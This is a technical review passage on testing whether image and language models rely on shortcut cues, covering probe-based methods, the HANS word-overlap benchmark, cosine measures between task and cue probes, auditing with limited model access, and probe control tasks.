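The correlation was strongest where the researchers had strengthened the link between age and disease, and was not significant where they had removed it. This is good evidence that the test responds to shortcuts.

The same experiment shows that how well a network encodes age is a poor measure of its fairness. Brown and colleagues selected networks from which probes could predict age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and by about 47% per decade in those trained on biased data.

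Brown and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut based on race in networks trained to detect enlarged hearts on CheXpert. The correlation between the encoding of race and unfairness was 0.469, and some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary ones without performing worse. The erasure study gave the conflicting impression that race hardly matters, but it tested something different. Kim and colleagues altered the features of frozen networks and compared AUROCs, while Brown and colleagues retrained whole networks and compared error rates at a cut-off.

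Brown and colleagues found no significant sign that networks detecting acne in skin images used age as a shortcut, although the networks encoded age strongly. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions, and the networks detected acne much less often in older people. But this disparity did not change systematically with how strongly the networks encoded age (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075).

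That is weak evidence that age played no part. The correlation for pleural effusion in the original data was only slightly stronger, at −0.224, and Brown and colleagues counted it as a shortcut because its p-value was below 0.05. The acne result is consistent with either no shortcut or a small one, though a small shortcut would leave most of the unfairness unexplained.

The method also tests a way of training rather than one finished network. Changing the signal from the age output affects everything the shared layers learn, so a network that encodes age less may also differ in other ways that affect its fairness. A hospital that has bought a finished model cannot run the test, because the test requires the training data and enough computing power to train the network many times.

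## Word-overlap shortcuts in language models

Testing whether a model uses a cue is easier in text than in medical images. Editing a hospital's traces out of a brain scan may also remove signs of the disease, but researchers can delete a prefix from a sentence without changing the other words. They can also add such a cue to any share of the training examples.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of features for each token. In every layer, components called attention heads pass information between tokens. Skip connections add the layer's results to the existing features, which carries cues forward as in a ResNet. A probe can take as input the features of one token or the average of the features over all tokens.

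### One sentence pair

In natural language inference, a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis, so a model that predicts "yes" whenever the words overlap will get the first pair right and the second wrong.

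*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that 2,158 examples in MNLI, a standard training collection, support this rule and 261 contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could handle those with a second crude rule.

They then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Half of the pairs contradict the overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it. Four models trained on MNLI, including the transformer BERT, mostly scored below 10% on these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs in which the subject and object had simply swapped places. In *UNMASK* (2026), a version of BERT with 84.6% accuracy on MNLI still scored 9.5% on the pairs that contradict the overlap rule.

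### How the shortcut appears during fine-tuning

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) tracked these rules across the 24 layers of BERT-large. They fine-tuned the model on 25 to 16,000 MNLI examples. For the probes, they turned each sentence pair into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no".

The supervised probe was a logistic regression trained on the correct labels. The unsupervised probe, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the features that gives the two statements opposite answers, since only one of them can be true. The table gives the accuracy of both probes at layer 23.

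| Fine-tuning examples | Supervised, MNLI | Supervised, HANS | Unsupervised, MNLI | Unsupervised, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux measure reliance on the shortcut by the gap between the supervised scores on MNLI and HANS. Before fine-tuning, the scores were 0.59 and 0.61, so the pretrained model showed no sign of the shortcut. The gap appeared between 1,000 and 8,000 examples and disappeared when the training data included HANS. It did not grow between 8,000 and 16,000 examples, so there is stronger evidence that the shortcut emerges with fine-tuning than that it keeps growing with more data. The researchers could not fully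 explain why the score on HANS dropped to 0.58. The drop was smaller at layer 24.

The gap between probe accuracy on MNLI and on HANS grew most in the layers near the output. In the model trained on 16,000 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose from 0.61 at layer 19 to 0.84 at layer 21, while accuracy on HANS stayed at 0.57. Accuracy on HANS then rose in later layers, so the gap was widest at layer 21.

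The model's own answers on HANS were no better than chance, although the supervised probe reached 0.72. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the model retains task-relevant information while it answers by the shortcut. This agrees with what Kirichenko and colleagues found in image networks, but the evidence is weaker here. Every HANS template has a single correct answer, so a probe trained and tested on the same templates could score well by recognising the template, without any information about who paid whom. The probe also reached 0.68 after only 100 fine-tuning examples, when the model had hardly begun to learn the task. Testing the probe on templates absent from its training data would help settle the question.

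The unsupervised probe never exceeded 0.53 on HANS unless fine-tuning had included HANS examples. The researchers suggest that reliance on the shortcut may therefore be even stronger than the supervised scores indicate. But this probe was unstable, and after fine-tuning on 16,000 examples, its five runs on MNLI ranged from 0.52 to 0.88, with three close to chance. It could have scored low on HANS because it did not find the right direction.

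### The angle between two probes

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, used both a task probe and a cue probe at every layer of two small models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. If w_t and w_c are the weights of the two probes, the proposed measure of reliance is the absolute cosine similarity between them:

|cos(w_t, w_c)| = |w_t · w_c| / (‖w_t‖ ‖w_c‖).

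The absolute cosine between the task probe's weights and the cue probe's weights is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they lie on the same line. Suppose a layer has one feature for sentiment and one for capital letters, and the cue probe has weights (0, 1). A task probe with weights (1, 0) gives a cosine of 0. If the task probe also uses capitals, with weights (1, 1), the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

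Singh planted two cues in SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled positive or negative. One put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The other added "Speaker 1:" to positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" to negative ones. A third cue, word overlap in MNLI, occurred naturally. The table gives results when 99% of training examples followed the cue. The gap is accuracy on test examples that follow the cue minus accuracy on examples without it or, for overlap, on a balanced set. The cosines are approximate ranges for the deep layers during training.

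| Cue | Model | Gap (percentage points) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 51 | 0.26–0.28 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 39 | 0.31–0.34 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 30 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 15 | 0.08–0.14 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 15 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 14 | 0.06–0.11 |

Singh reports that the cosine tracks the loss of accuracy, but gives no correlation coefficient. Capitals have both the highest cosines and the largest gaps, but otherwise the relationship is weak. Llama's cosines for the prefix and for word overlap are about the same, although the gap for the prefix is twice as large. Gemma has a higher cosine than Llama for capitals but a smaller gap.

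### Using the angle to prevent shortcuts

Singh also added a penalty to the training loss, with a weight of 0.1. It discourages correlation between an example's position along the task direction and its position along the cue direction in the last layer. The table gives accuracy without the cue, or with the cue balanced for word overlap.

| Cue | Model | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
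| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |

The penalty removed most of the gap for the natural shortcut, word overlap, but failed on the planted prefix. Singh attributes the failure to the directions for the prefix already being nearly perpendicular, with a final cosine below 0.01 after ordinary training. In the deep-layer measurements, however, the cosines for the prefix were about as high as those for word overlap, so a developer could not have used them to predict where the penalty would help.

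The gains need replication. All four are exactly 10.0 points, which would be very unlikely in separate experiments. The study also includes plots of repeated runs from different random starts, but the variation is labeled "illustrative" in the plot titles.

The natural cue also complicates the comparison with unbiased training. For word overlap, a ratio of 0% means that every training example contradicts the cue. At that ratio, Llama scored 17 points lower on examples that follow the cue than on balanced ones. Singh attributes the gap to the balanced set being easier, but the model may have learned the reverse rule, that overlap means the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

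### What the angle depends on

A task probe and a cue probe can align because their labels are correlated, even if the model ignores the cue. Suppose a layer has one feature for the task and one for the cue, each equal to its label (1 or −1) plus independent noise with variance 1. Let r be the correlation between the two labels in the probes' training data. Least squares gives the task probe weights proportional to (2 − r², r) and the cue probe weights proportional to (r, 2 − r²).

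| Examples where the two labels match | r | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The layer encodes the task and the cue in the same way in every row, and the calculation does not use the model's own classifier. A model that gave the cue no weight would still have a cosine of 0.87 if the probes' labels matched in 90% of examples.

In this example, the noise makes both features useful to each probe. Kumar and colleagues prove that the problem can occur even when the cue feature alone separates the classes perfectly. A probe that maximises its margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples) will still use task features whenever they also separate those examples correctly, because this widens the margin.

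Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, observed the same tendency in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. They trained a probe for a concept such as "horse" and collected images without horses that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to separate those images from other images without horses. Across 148 concepts, the second probes still detected the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes, and the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.62. The ordinary probes had evidently learned much of what usually accompanies the concept.

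Balanced data reduces the problem of correlated labels. Singh used a balanced set of 100 SST-2 examples, half of them with the cue. Correlated labels would not explain the high cosines if capitals and sentiment were unrelated in that set. But they could if half the sentences received the usual cue, because all the sentences in capitals would then be negative.

Fitting the probes on 100 examples also makes their directions noisy. The weights of a regularised linear probe are a linear combination of its training examples, so here they lie in a space of at most 100 dimensions. Two random directions in a 100-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.08, so the cosines of around 0.1 for the prefix may be little more than chance. Refitting the probes with shuffled labels would provide a baseline.

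The measure can also miss a shortcut. In the earlier example of networks A and B, probes trained on balanced images have weights (1, 0) for the lung and (0, 1) for the drain, so the cosine is 0 in both networks. But B's classifier gives the drain four times as much weight as the lung. Llama's gap of 30 points for the speaker prefix may be a real case of this.

Text allows a more direct test at the last layer, where the classifier is linear. If the classifier has weight vector w and receives features h₁ for a sentence with the cue and h₀ for the sentence without it, removing the cue lowers the score by exactly w · (h₁ − h₀), which can be calculated without probes. Researchers can also use edited text to check probes. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), probes for grammatical gender and number in three language models lost accuracy on edited sentences, so they had partly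 relied on correlated cues.

A large cosine may also reflect a real relationship between two properties. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so some alignment between the toxicity and sentiment directions may be unavoidable.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) used exact edits to test whether language models respond to irrelevant details. Such a detail is strictly a shortcut only if it predicts the answer in the training data, but the test for whether a model uses it is the same. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it gave to that answer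 was 2.8 times lower at 80 square metres than at 10.

The researchers built 155 families of four prompts and used algebra software to prove that the changing detail cannot affect the answer. For a correct answer y, a first prompt x₀ and the other prompts xⱼ, they define sensitivity as

S = max over j of [log p(y | x₀) − log p(y | xⱼ)].

A family counted as sensitive if S was at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of 1.65 or more. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 families and Llama-3.1-8B on 32, with only 25 in common.

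The largest effects occurred when an irrelevant number nearly matched the answer, but these are hard to interpret. In one problem, the correct torque was 6.928 newton-metres and the prompt mentioned an unrelated torque of 6.9. Qwen's probability for the correct answer fell from about 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²⁴, and it answered incorrectly in all four versions. Both probabilities are negligible, so the drop reveals little about the model's confidence.

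Mishra and colleagues then trained a probe on Qwen's features at the last prompt token, averaged over the four versions, to predict which families were sensitive. They held out one whole family at a time and compared the probe with other predictors.

| Predictor of sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe for whether Qwen answers correctly | 0.766 |
| Sensitivity probe, layer 18 of 28 | 0.760 |
| Uncertainty about the next token (entropy) | 0.727 |
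| Comparing the answers to two versions | 0.668 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 0.567 |

The sensitivity probe did better than predictions based on the words of the prompt, so it detected something the model had computed. Its advantage over entropy was not statistically significant. It retained an AUROC of 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that the correctness probe could explain. A probe for the value of the irrelevant detail reached only 0.532.

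One control raises doubts about these scores. When the researchers held out whole areas of physics, the probe scored 0.750, but it still averaged 0.734 with shuffled labels. That average should be about 0.5, so either the shuffling preserved much of the original pattern or the procedure leaked information. Also, 71% of held-out families shared a group of similar templates with families in the training data.

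On 15 families built later, a probe at layer 16 scored 0.820 overall, but only 0.667 and 0.688 within the families' two types of detail. As with the PadChest scanners, much of the overall score came from comparisons between groups.

To locate the sensitivity, Mishra and colleagues disabled four attention heads in layer 16 and measured recovery, the share of S that disappears, on 20 strongly sensitive families. Recovery averaged 1.87, so disabling the heads more than cancelled the drop. Disabling one of the heads alone gave 1.85. Random changes of the same size gave 0.02, and accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed. Substituting activations from a non-sensitive family with an irrelevant detail gave 0.59, so about a third of the effect was not specific to sensitivity. The method had no reliable effect in Llama or in a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

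The same attention heads mattered for unrelated variables, such as a wall temperature, and for irrelevant numbers in the same units as the answer. Yet the sensitivity probes for these two types of detail were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.018. Perpendicular probe directions therefore do not imply separate mechanisms.

### Image transformers

A researcher can fit the same probes and calculate the same cosine in an image transformer, with patches as the tokens. Correlated labels have the same effect there because it is a property of linear probes and does not depend on the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments also suggest that core features survive in image transformers, since a new last layer could repair most of the forgetting in DeiT-Ti.

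The layer depths found in BERT may not apply to image transformers. BERT's gap between MNLI and HANS appeared in the last few layers, whereas DeiT-Ti encoded watermarks mainly in its first two blocks. Singh tested the cosine and the penalty only on language models, and Mishra and colleagues limit their claims to text. It remains open whether the cosine measures reliance in an image transformer and whether disabling a few heads could remove a visual shortcut.

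*Representation Is Not Reliance* offers another approach for vision models, which is to isolate candidate visual concepts in a network trained with a shortcut and trace their effects. Planted marks allow tests as exact as those on text, but natural chest drains do not. Averaging over patches would also dilute a drain's signal, so its cosine could be low even if the network relies on the drain.

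## What can be checked with few labels or without the model's internals

Most of the researchers behind these tests had the model, its training data and labels for the cue. An outside auditor, or a hospital that has bought a finished model, usually lacks some of these. The vendor may keep the weights secret, privacy rules may forbid sharing the training images, and often nobody has recorded which patients had a drain. The table shows which checks are still possible.

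| What the auditor has | Possible checks | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and disease labels | Overall AUROC, calibration | Whether any cue affects the scores |
| Outputs, disease labels and cue labels | AUROC and true positive rate by subgroup, pairs from different scanners | Whether the cue or the mix of patients causes a gap |
| Outputs for any image the auditor submits | Comparing an image with an edited copy | Where in the network the cue has its effect |
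| Final embeddings and cue labels | Cue probe on the last layer | Depth, and whether the classifier uses the cue |
| Final embeddings, disease labels and the classifier's weights | Searching for shortcut directions, retraining the last layer; with cue labels, erasing the cue's direction | Depth |
| All weights, and local images with labels | Task and cue probes at every layer, confidence curves, replacing activations | How a clean network would compare |
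| All weights and the training images | Prediction depth | How a clean network would compare |
| The whole training set-up and clean data | Training a clean twin, retraining blocks | Cues that nobody has thought of |

An auditor who can only submit images and read the scores can still test directly whether the model uses a cue, by covering a scanner's "R" or editing out a drain and checking whether the scores change. Access to the layers mainly helps locate the effect, so it does not always provide stronger evidence.

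An auditor can fill some of the gaps. For prediction depth, an auditor could use local images with disease labels as neighbours instead of the training images, although the resulting depths would not be comparable with published ones. People without medical training can label some cues, as two did for Cheplygina and colleagues by labelling drains in thousands of X-rays. A clean network is harder to replace, because a small clean subset of data, like the one Boland and colleagues used for their teacher network, helps only an auditor who can train networks.

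### When only summary figures leave the hospital

A hospital that cannot release images may agree to run the model itself and send out totals. An old example shows how much a few totals contain. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, used the ratings that one reader gave to CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems:

| Patients | Definitely normal | Probably normal | Questionable | Probably abnormal | Definitely abnormal |
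|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without disease | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| With disease | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 |

These ten counts are enough to calculate the AUROC. There are 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs of one patient with disease and one without. The reader ranked 2,642 of them correctly, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.893.

A hospital could do the same with a model's scores. If it sorts the scores into 20 ranges and, within each range, counts the patients in the four groups defined by disease (present or absent) and drain (present or absent), it needs to send only 80 numbers. From these the auditor can calculate the AUROC of each subgroup, its true positive rate at several cut-offs and an approximate calibration plot.

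The auditor can also get summary figures for each layer by sending a script that fits a probe at each depth inside the hospital and returns its AUROC and mean confidence. With 17 probes and two groups of patients, the script returns 68 numbers. The vendor has to allow this, because a sealed program that returns only scores gives the hospital no activations to probe. Fitting the probes outside the hospital is less practical. A least-squares probe needs only sums over patients, but 2,048 features require about 2.1 million sums, which could reveal a lot about individuals when there are only a few hundred patients.

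Small groups create a similar privacy problem. If only four patients have a pneumothorax, a table of counts nearly reveals each of their scores. A hospital that withholds small counts to protect privacy will withhold the ones that matter most for a rare disease.

The auditor also can't look at the images. Pedersen and colleagues found unlabelled drains and the letter "R" by inspecting X-rays, and a table of scores would not have shown either. Someone at the hospital would have to inspect a sample, especially the images with unexpected scores.

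### Thirteen detectors on the last layer

*ShortKit-ML*, a software package described in an April 2026 preprint, is meant for auditors who have embeddings and labels but not the rest of the model. Its developers tested 13 of its 20 detection methods, because the other seven need gradients, intermediate activations, examples of a concept or additional trained models.

The package treats a shortcut as a leftover dependence between the embedding E and an attribute A, such as sex, among patients with the same label Y:

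I(E; A | Y) > 0.

This definition covers whether a network encodes an attribute, not whether it uses that attribute to make predictions. Almost any image network will meet it when the attribute is sex, which Glocker and colleagues could read even from a network trained on photographs. *ShortKit-ML* accepts this limit and describes a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

One detector looks for the dependence with a linear cue probe, another looks for clusters of embeddings associated with the attribute, and a third tests each dimension for a difference between groups. Others compare a classifier's decisions or errors between groups. The package counts how many detectors raise an alarm.

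To check the count, the developers generated artificial embeddings from random numbers and shifted a few dimensions between two groups. The effect size gives the shift in standard deviations. They used 12 detectors, because the thirteenth needs two attributes at once. These are the results for 1,000 embeddings with 128 dimensions:

| Effect size | Detectors that raised an alarm | At least 7 of 12? |
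|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cue) | 3 or more | No |
| 0.2 | 5 | No |
| 0.5 | 7–8 | Yes |
| 0.8 to 2.0 | 8 | Yes |

Three of the 12 detectors raised an alarm on every dataset without a cue. Requiring seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms. Four other detectors never raised an alarm at any effect size, so only five responded to the cue. Because three detectors always raise an alarm, the rule amounts to requiring four of the five responsive detectors to agree.

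The margin is smaller for longer embeddings. With 512 dimensions, two of the five also raised an alarm on every dataset without a cue, which brings the number of constant alarms to five. One of the two is the frequency detector, which examines the top 5% of the dimensions by default, according to the package's documentation, MIT Critical Data's *Frequency Detector*. The test of individual dimensions, which had a false alarm rate of 40% even with 128 dimensions, could add a sixth alarm. The rule produced no false alarms at 512 dimensions, but many real embeddings are longer, such as those from RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model (768 dimensions), and ResNet-50 (2,048).

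The rule also misses weak cues. At an effect size of 0.2, the test of individual dimensions found exactly the ones the developers had shifted, but too few other detectors flagged the cue.

### Agreement on real X-rays

The developers then applied all 13 detectors to embeddings of chest X-rays and, for comparison, celebrity portraits. The last column leaves out the three detectors that always raised an alarm on artificial data.

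| Images | Attribute | Alarms, of 13 | Adjusted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (2,000 images, 7 networks) | Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| CheXpert | Age, race | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| MIMIC-CXR (about 1,491 images, 4 networks) | Sex | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Age, race | 5 | 2 |
| CelebA (10,000 images, 1 network) | Gender | 10 | 7 |

An adjusted agreement of 2 to 5 out of 10 is moderate at best. This score still includes the frequency detector, which was unreliable on long embeddings. Without that detector, only the clustering method flagged race in three of the four MIMIC-CXR networks.

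The detectors also behaved differently on real data, so false alarm rates measured on random numbers are a poor guide to what an alarm means on X-rays. One detector, which compares the groups' average embeddings, flagged pure noise whenever there were at least 256 dimensions but flagged none of the attributes in the X-rays. The test of individual dimensions detected even the weakest planted cue but missed sex in RAD-DINO's embeddings of MIMIC-CXR, although a probe could predict it almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.990. Demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive prediction, flagged every artificial dataset but none of the attributes in MedSigLIP's embeddings of MIMIC-CXR. Strictly, MedSigLIP's adjusted counts should therefore be 3 or 4 instead of 2 or 3.

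No attribute reached seven alarms on the full MIMIC-CXR sample. An auditor applying the rule that worked on artificial data would therefore have reported no shortcut risk for sex in RAD-DINO.

Using many detectors added little information about which attributes the networks encoded. In all 11 combinations of network and X-ray collection, each of the 12 detectors other than the linear probe gave the same verdict for sex, age and race. Only the probe gave a different verdict for sex than for age and race in any combination. The developers noticed that the verdicts for age and race were identical and attributed this to the fixed thresholds.

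The probe flagged sex in most networks but never race. The developers suggest that the networks encode race in a weaker or less linear form. But Glocker and colleagues predicted race from CheXpert features using a linear layer, with an AUROC of about 0.78. If the two groups are the same size and their scores are normally distributed with equal spread, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%. *ShortKit-ML* treats 70% as a sign of high risk, so whether it flags race could depend only on where the threshold is set.

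### Why an embedding has no depth

A detector that receives only embeddings and labels cannot determine the depth at which a cue appeared. Suppose two networks give the same embedding for every image, but one extracts the drain in its first block and carries it to the end through skip connections, while the other computes it only in its last block. The detector has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same result. A confidence curve computed from the embeddings alone would have only one point.

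Embeddings without the classifier also can't reveal use, as in the example of networks A and B.

An auditor who has both embeddings and outputs can close this second gap. If the last layer is linear, the log odds of the predicted risk equal w·h + b, where h is the embedding, w the layer's weights and b its bias. For an embedding with 2,048 features, the unknowns are 2,048 weights and one bias, so the embeddings and outputs of 2,049 sufficiently varied images determine them exactly. If the outputs are rounded, the auditor would need more images and could only estimate the weights and bias. The auditor could then erase the information about the drain from the embeddings and apply the model's own classifier.

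### Searching without cue labels

All 13 detectors need labels for the patients' sex, age or race, and none can find a cue that nobody has labelled. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) proposed a search that needs only embeddings, disease labels and the classifier. It looks for features shared by images that belong to different classes but receive the same prediction. If the classifier predicts pneumothorax for both a healthy patient and a sick one, whatever their embeddings have in common may have caused the mistake.

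The method represents the suspected shortcuts as K directions, the columns of a matrix A. For an embedding v, the part that lies along these directions is

Pv, with P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

For each class y, the method collects images that the model correctly assigned to y and images that it wrongly assigned to y. It then chooses A to minimise the average of

loss(classifier(Pv), y) + η‖Pv − v‖².

The first term is small if the classifier still predicts y when it receives only the suspected shortcut. The second term, weighted by η, keeps Pv close to the original embedding.

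Network B, for example, gives the lung feature a weight of 1 and the drain feature a weight of 4. It diagnoses pneumothorax in patients with drains whether they are sick, with features (2, 1), or healthy, with features (−2, 1). Keeping only the lung feature gives these patients scores of 2 and −2, so the classifier no longer gives them the same diagnosis. Keeping only the drain feature gives both a score of 4. The first term therefore favours the drain feature. A large η would make the search favour the lung feature instead, because the lung feature makes up more of the embedding.

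Zheng and colleagues then retrain the last layer so that it classifies the images correctly but has a high loss on the suspected shortcuts alone. They take the images from half of the validation set because a model gets most of its training images right, leaving few mistakes to learn from. In each class, they split the images into halves with high and low loss and keep those with the most confident predictions. For CheXpert, they keep a tenth, or about 1,100 images with a disease label and no cue label.

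The table gives accuracy in the worst group before and after retraining. In CheXpert, the classes are "finding" and "no finding", and the groups combine diagnosis, race and gender. The middle row shows results for Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, done here with class labels only.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
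| Last layer retrained with class labels | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Last layer retrained against suspected shortcuts | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

Of the rise from 22.0% to 75.0% on CheXpert, 50.7 points came from retraining without any search for shortcuts (middle row), and the search added 2.3. The rise therefore may not reflect the removal of a severe shortcut. Average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. One likely explanation is that the original classifier favoured the more common class, which gives a high average but a very poor result for groups in the other class. The search made a larger difference on CelebA, where it added 11 points.

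Another experiment on CheXpert weakens the evidence that the method found real shortcuts. Random directions, used in place of the learned ones, still gave better worst-group accuracy than retraining without this penalty. Zheng and colleagues note that the best number of directions, six, matches the number of race and gender combinations in the data. But they chose from only four values (2, 4, 6 and 8), so the match could easily be chance.

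In two datasets, the directions corresponded to known cues. The images closest to the two Waterbirds directions had land and water backgrounds, and those closest to the two CelebA directions showed men and women. An auditor could have a radiologist review the X-rays closest to each direction, and this may be the method's best use. The radiologist is necessary because a feature those X-rays share may not be a shortcut. For example, a fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and a model that confuses the two is making an ordinary mistake.

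Checking the result still requires cue labels. Zheng and colleagues chose their settings without cue labels but needed them to measure accuracy in the worst group.

### How many patients a subgroup needs

A subgroup's AUROC can be too uncertain to interpret even with perfect labels. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary between samples of the same size. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for it. Let θ be the true AUROC, m the number of patients with the disease and n the number without. Then

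SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (mn).

Q₁ is the chance that two random patients with the disease both score higher than one without it. Q₂ is the chance that one patient with the disease scores higher than two without it. These depend on the distribution of the scores, but a simple approximation works well:

Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

For θ = 0.85, Q₁ is 0.7391, Q₂ is 0.7811 and θ² is 0.7225. Now take 4 patients with the disease and 10,000 without:

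SE² = [0.1275 + 3 × 0.0166 + 9,999 × 0.0586] / 40,000 = 0.0146,

so the standard error is 0.121. With the same 10,000 healthy patients, it shrinks as follows:

| Patients with the disease | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.121 |
| 20 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.024 |
| 400 | 0.012 |
| 1,700 | 0.006 |

Adding healthy patients hardly helps. With 4 sick patients and only 40 healthy ones, the standard error would be 0.124.

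The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For four patients with the disease, as in one of Pedersen and colleagues' scanner groups, it would run from 0.61 to 1.09, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil warn against symmetric intervals when fewer than five independent pairs are expected to be misranked. The standard error here is 0.121, about the same as nine independent pairs would give. Only one or two of those would be misranked, so the auditor should use an exact, asymmetric interval.

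A comparison between subgroups needs even more patients, because both AUROCs are uncertain. Hanley and McNeil calculate that each subgroup needs 176 patients with the disease and 176 without to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90. At PadChest's pneumothorax rate of 0.4%, a hospital would need about 44,000 X-rays per subgroup to find 176 cases.

When cases are this rare, it is more practical to test the model on healthy patients. Suppose a model raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, and the auditor has 5,000 healthy patients with the cue and 5,000 without it. The standard error of the difference between their false alarm rates is only 0.6 percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 12% would be easy to detect. Such a rise could still come from other differences between the two groups, and it does not show whether the cue makes the model miss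 disease.

### Probes that can fit any labels

Small samples cause a different problem for probes. Fitting a linear probe on 2,048 features to 200 images means satisfying 200 equations with 2,049 unknowns. If no image's embedding is redundant given the others, an exact solution exists for any labels, even random ones. Perfect accuracy on those 200 images is therefore no evidence that the embedding encodes the cue.

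This remains true up to 2,049 images, and *ShortKit-ML* used 2,000 from CheXpert in its tests. Perfect separation is often possible above the limit too. RAD-DINO's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and a linear boundary could perfectly separate about 89% of all possible labellings of 1,491 images in general position. *ShortKit-ML* presents a plot in which these embeddings separate almost completely by sex. Such a plot is convincing only for images that were not used to choose the direction of the projection.

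The basic safeguard is to test the probe on new patients. Another is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and test it on held-out images. The AUROC should average about 0.5 over many shuffles, but it did not in Mishra and colleagues' physics experiment. The spread of these AUROCs also shows how high a probe can score by chance.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a stricter test for language models. A probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on could score well by memorising which word has which label. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which still uses the test, describes a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence. In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe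 can learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On ELMo, an early language model, the large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the control task, so it used its extra capacity mostly to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer helped, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help, although it was the most common way to restrain such probes.

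The control task can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself. Probe accuracy can therefore differ between layers because of how easily the probe can memorise.

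*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design and proposes a different one. A control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation and the task no longer resembles language. The choice of control may matter little in practice, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that the two approaches led to mostly the same choice of probes in English, French and Spanish.

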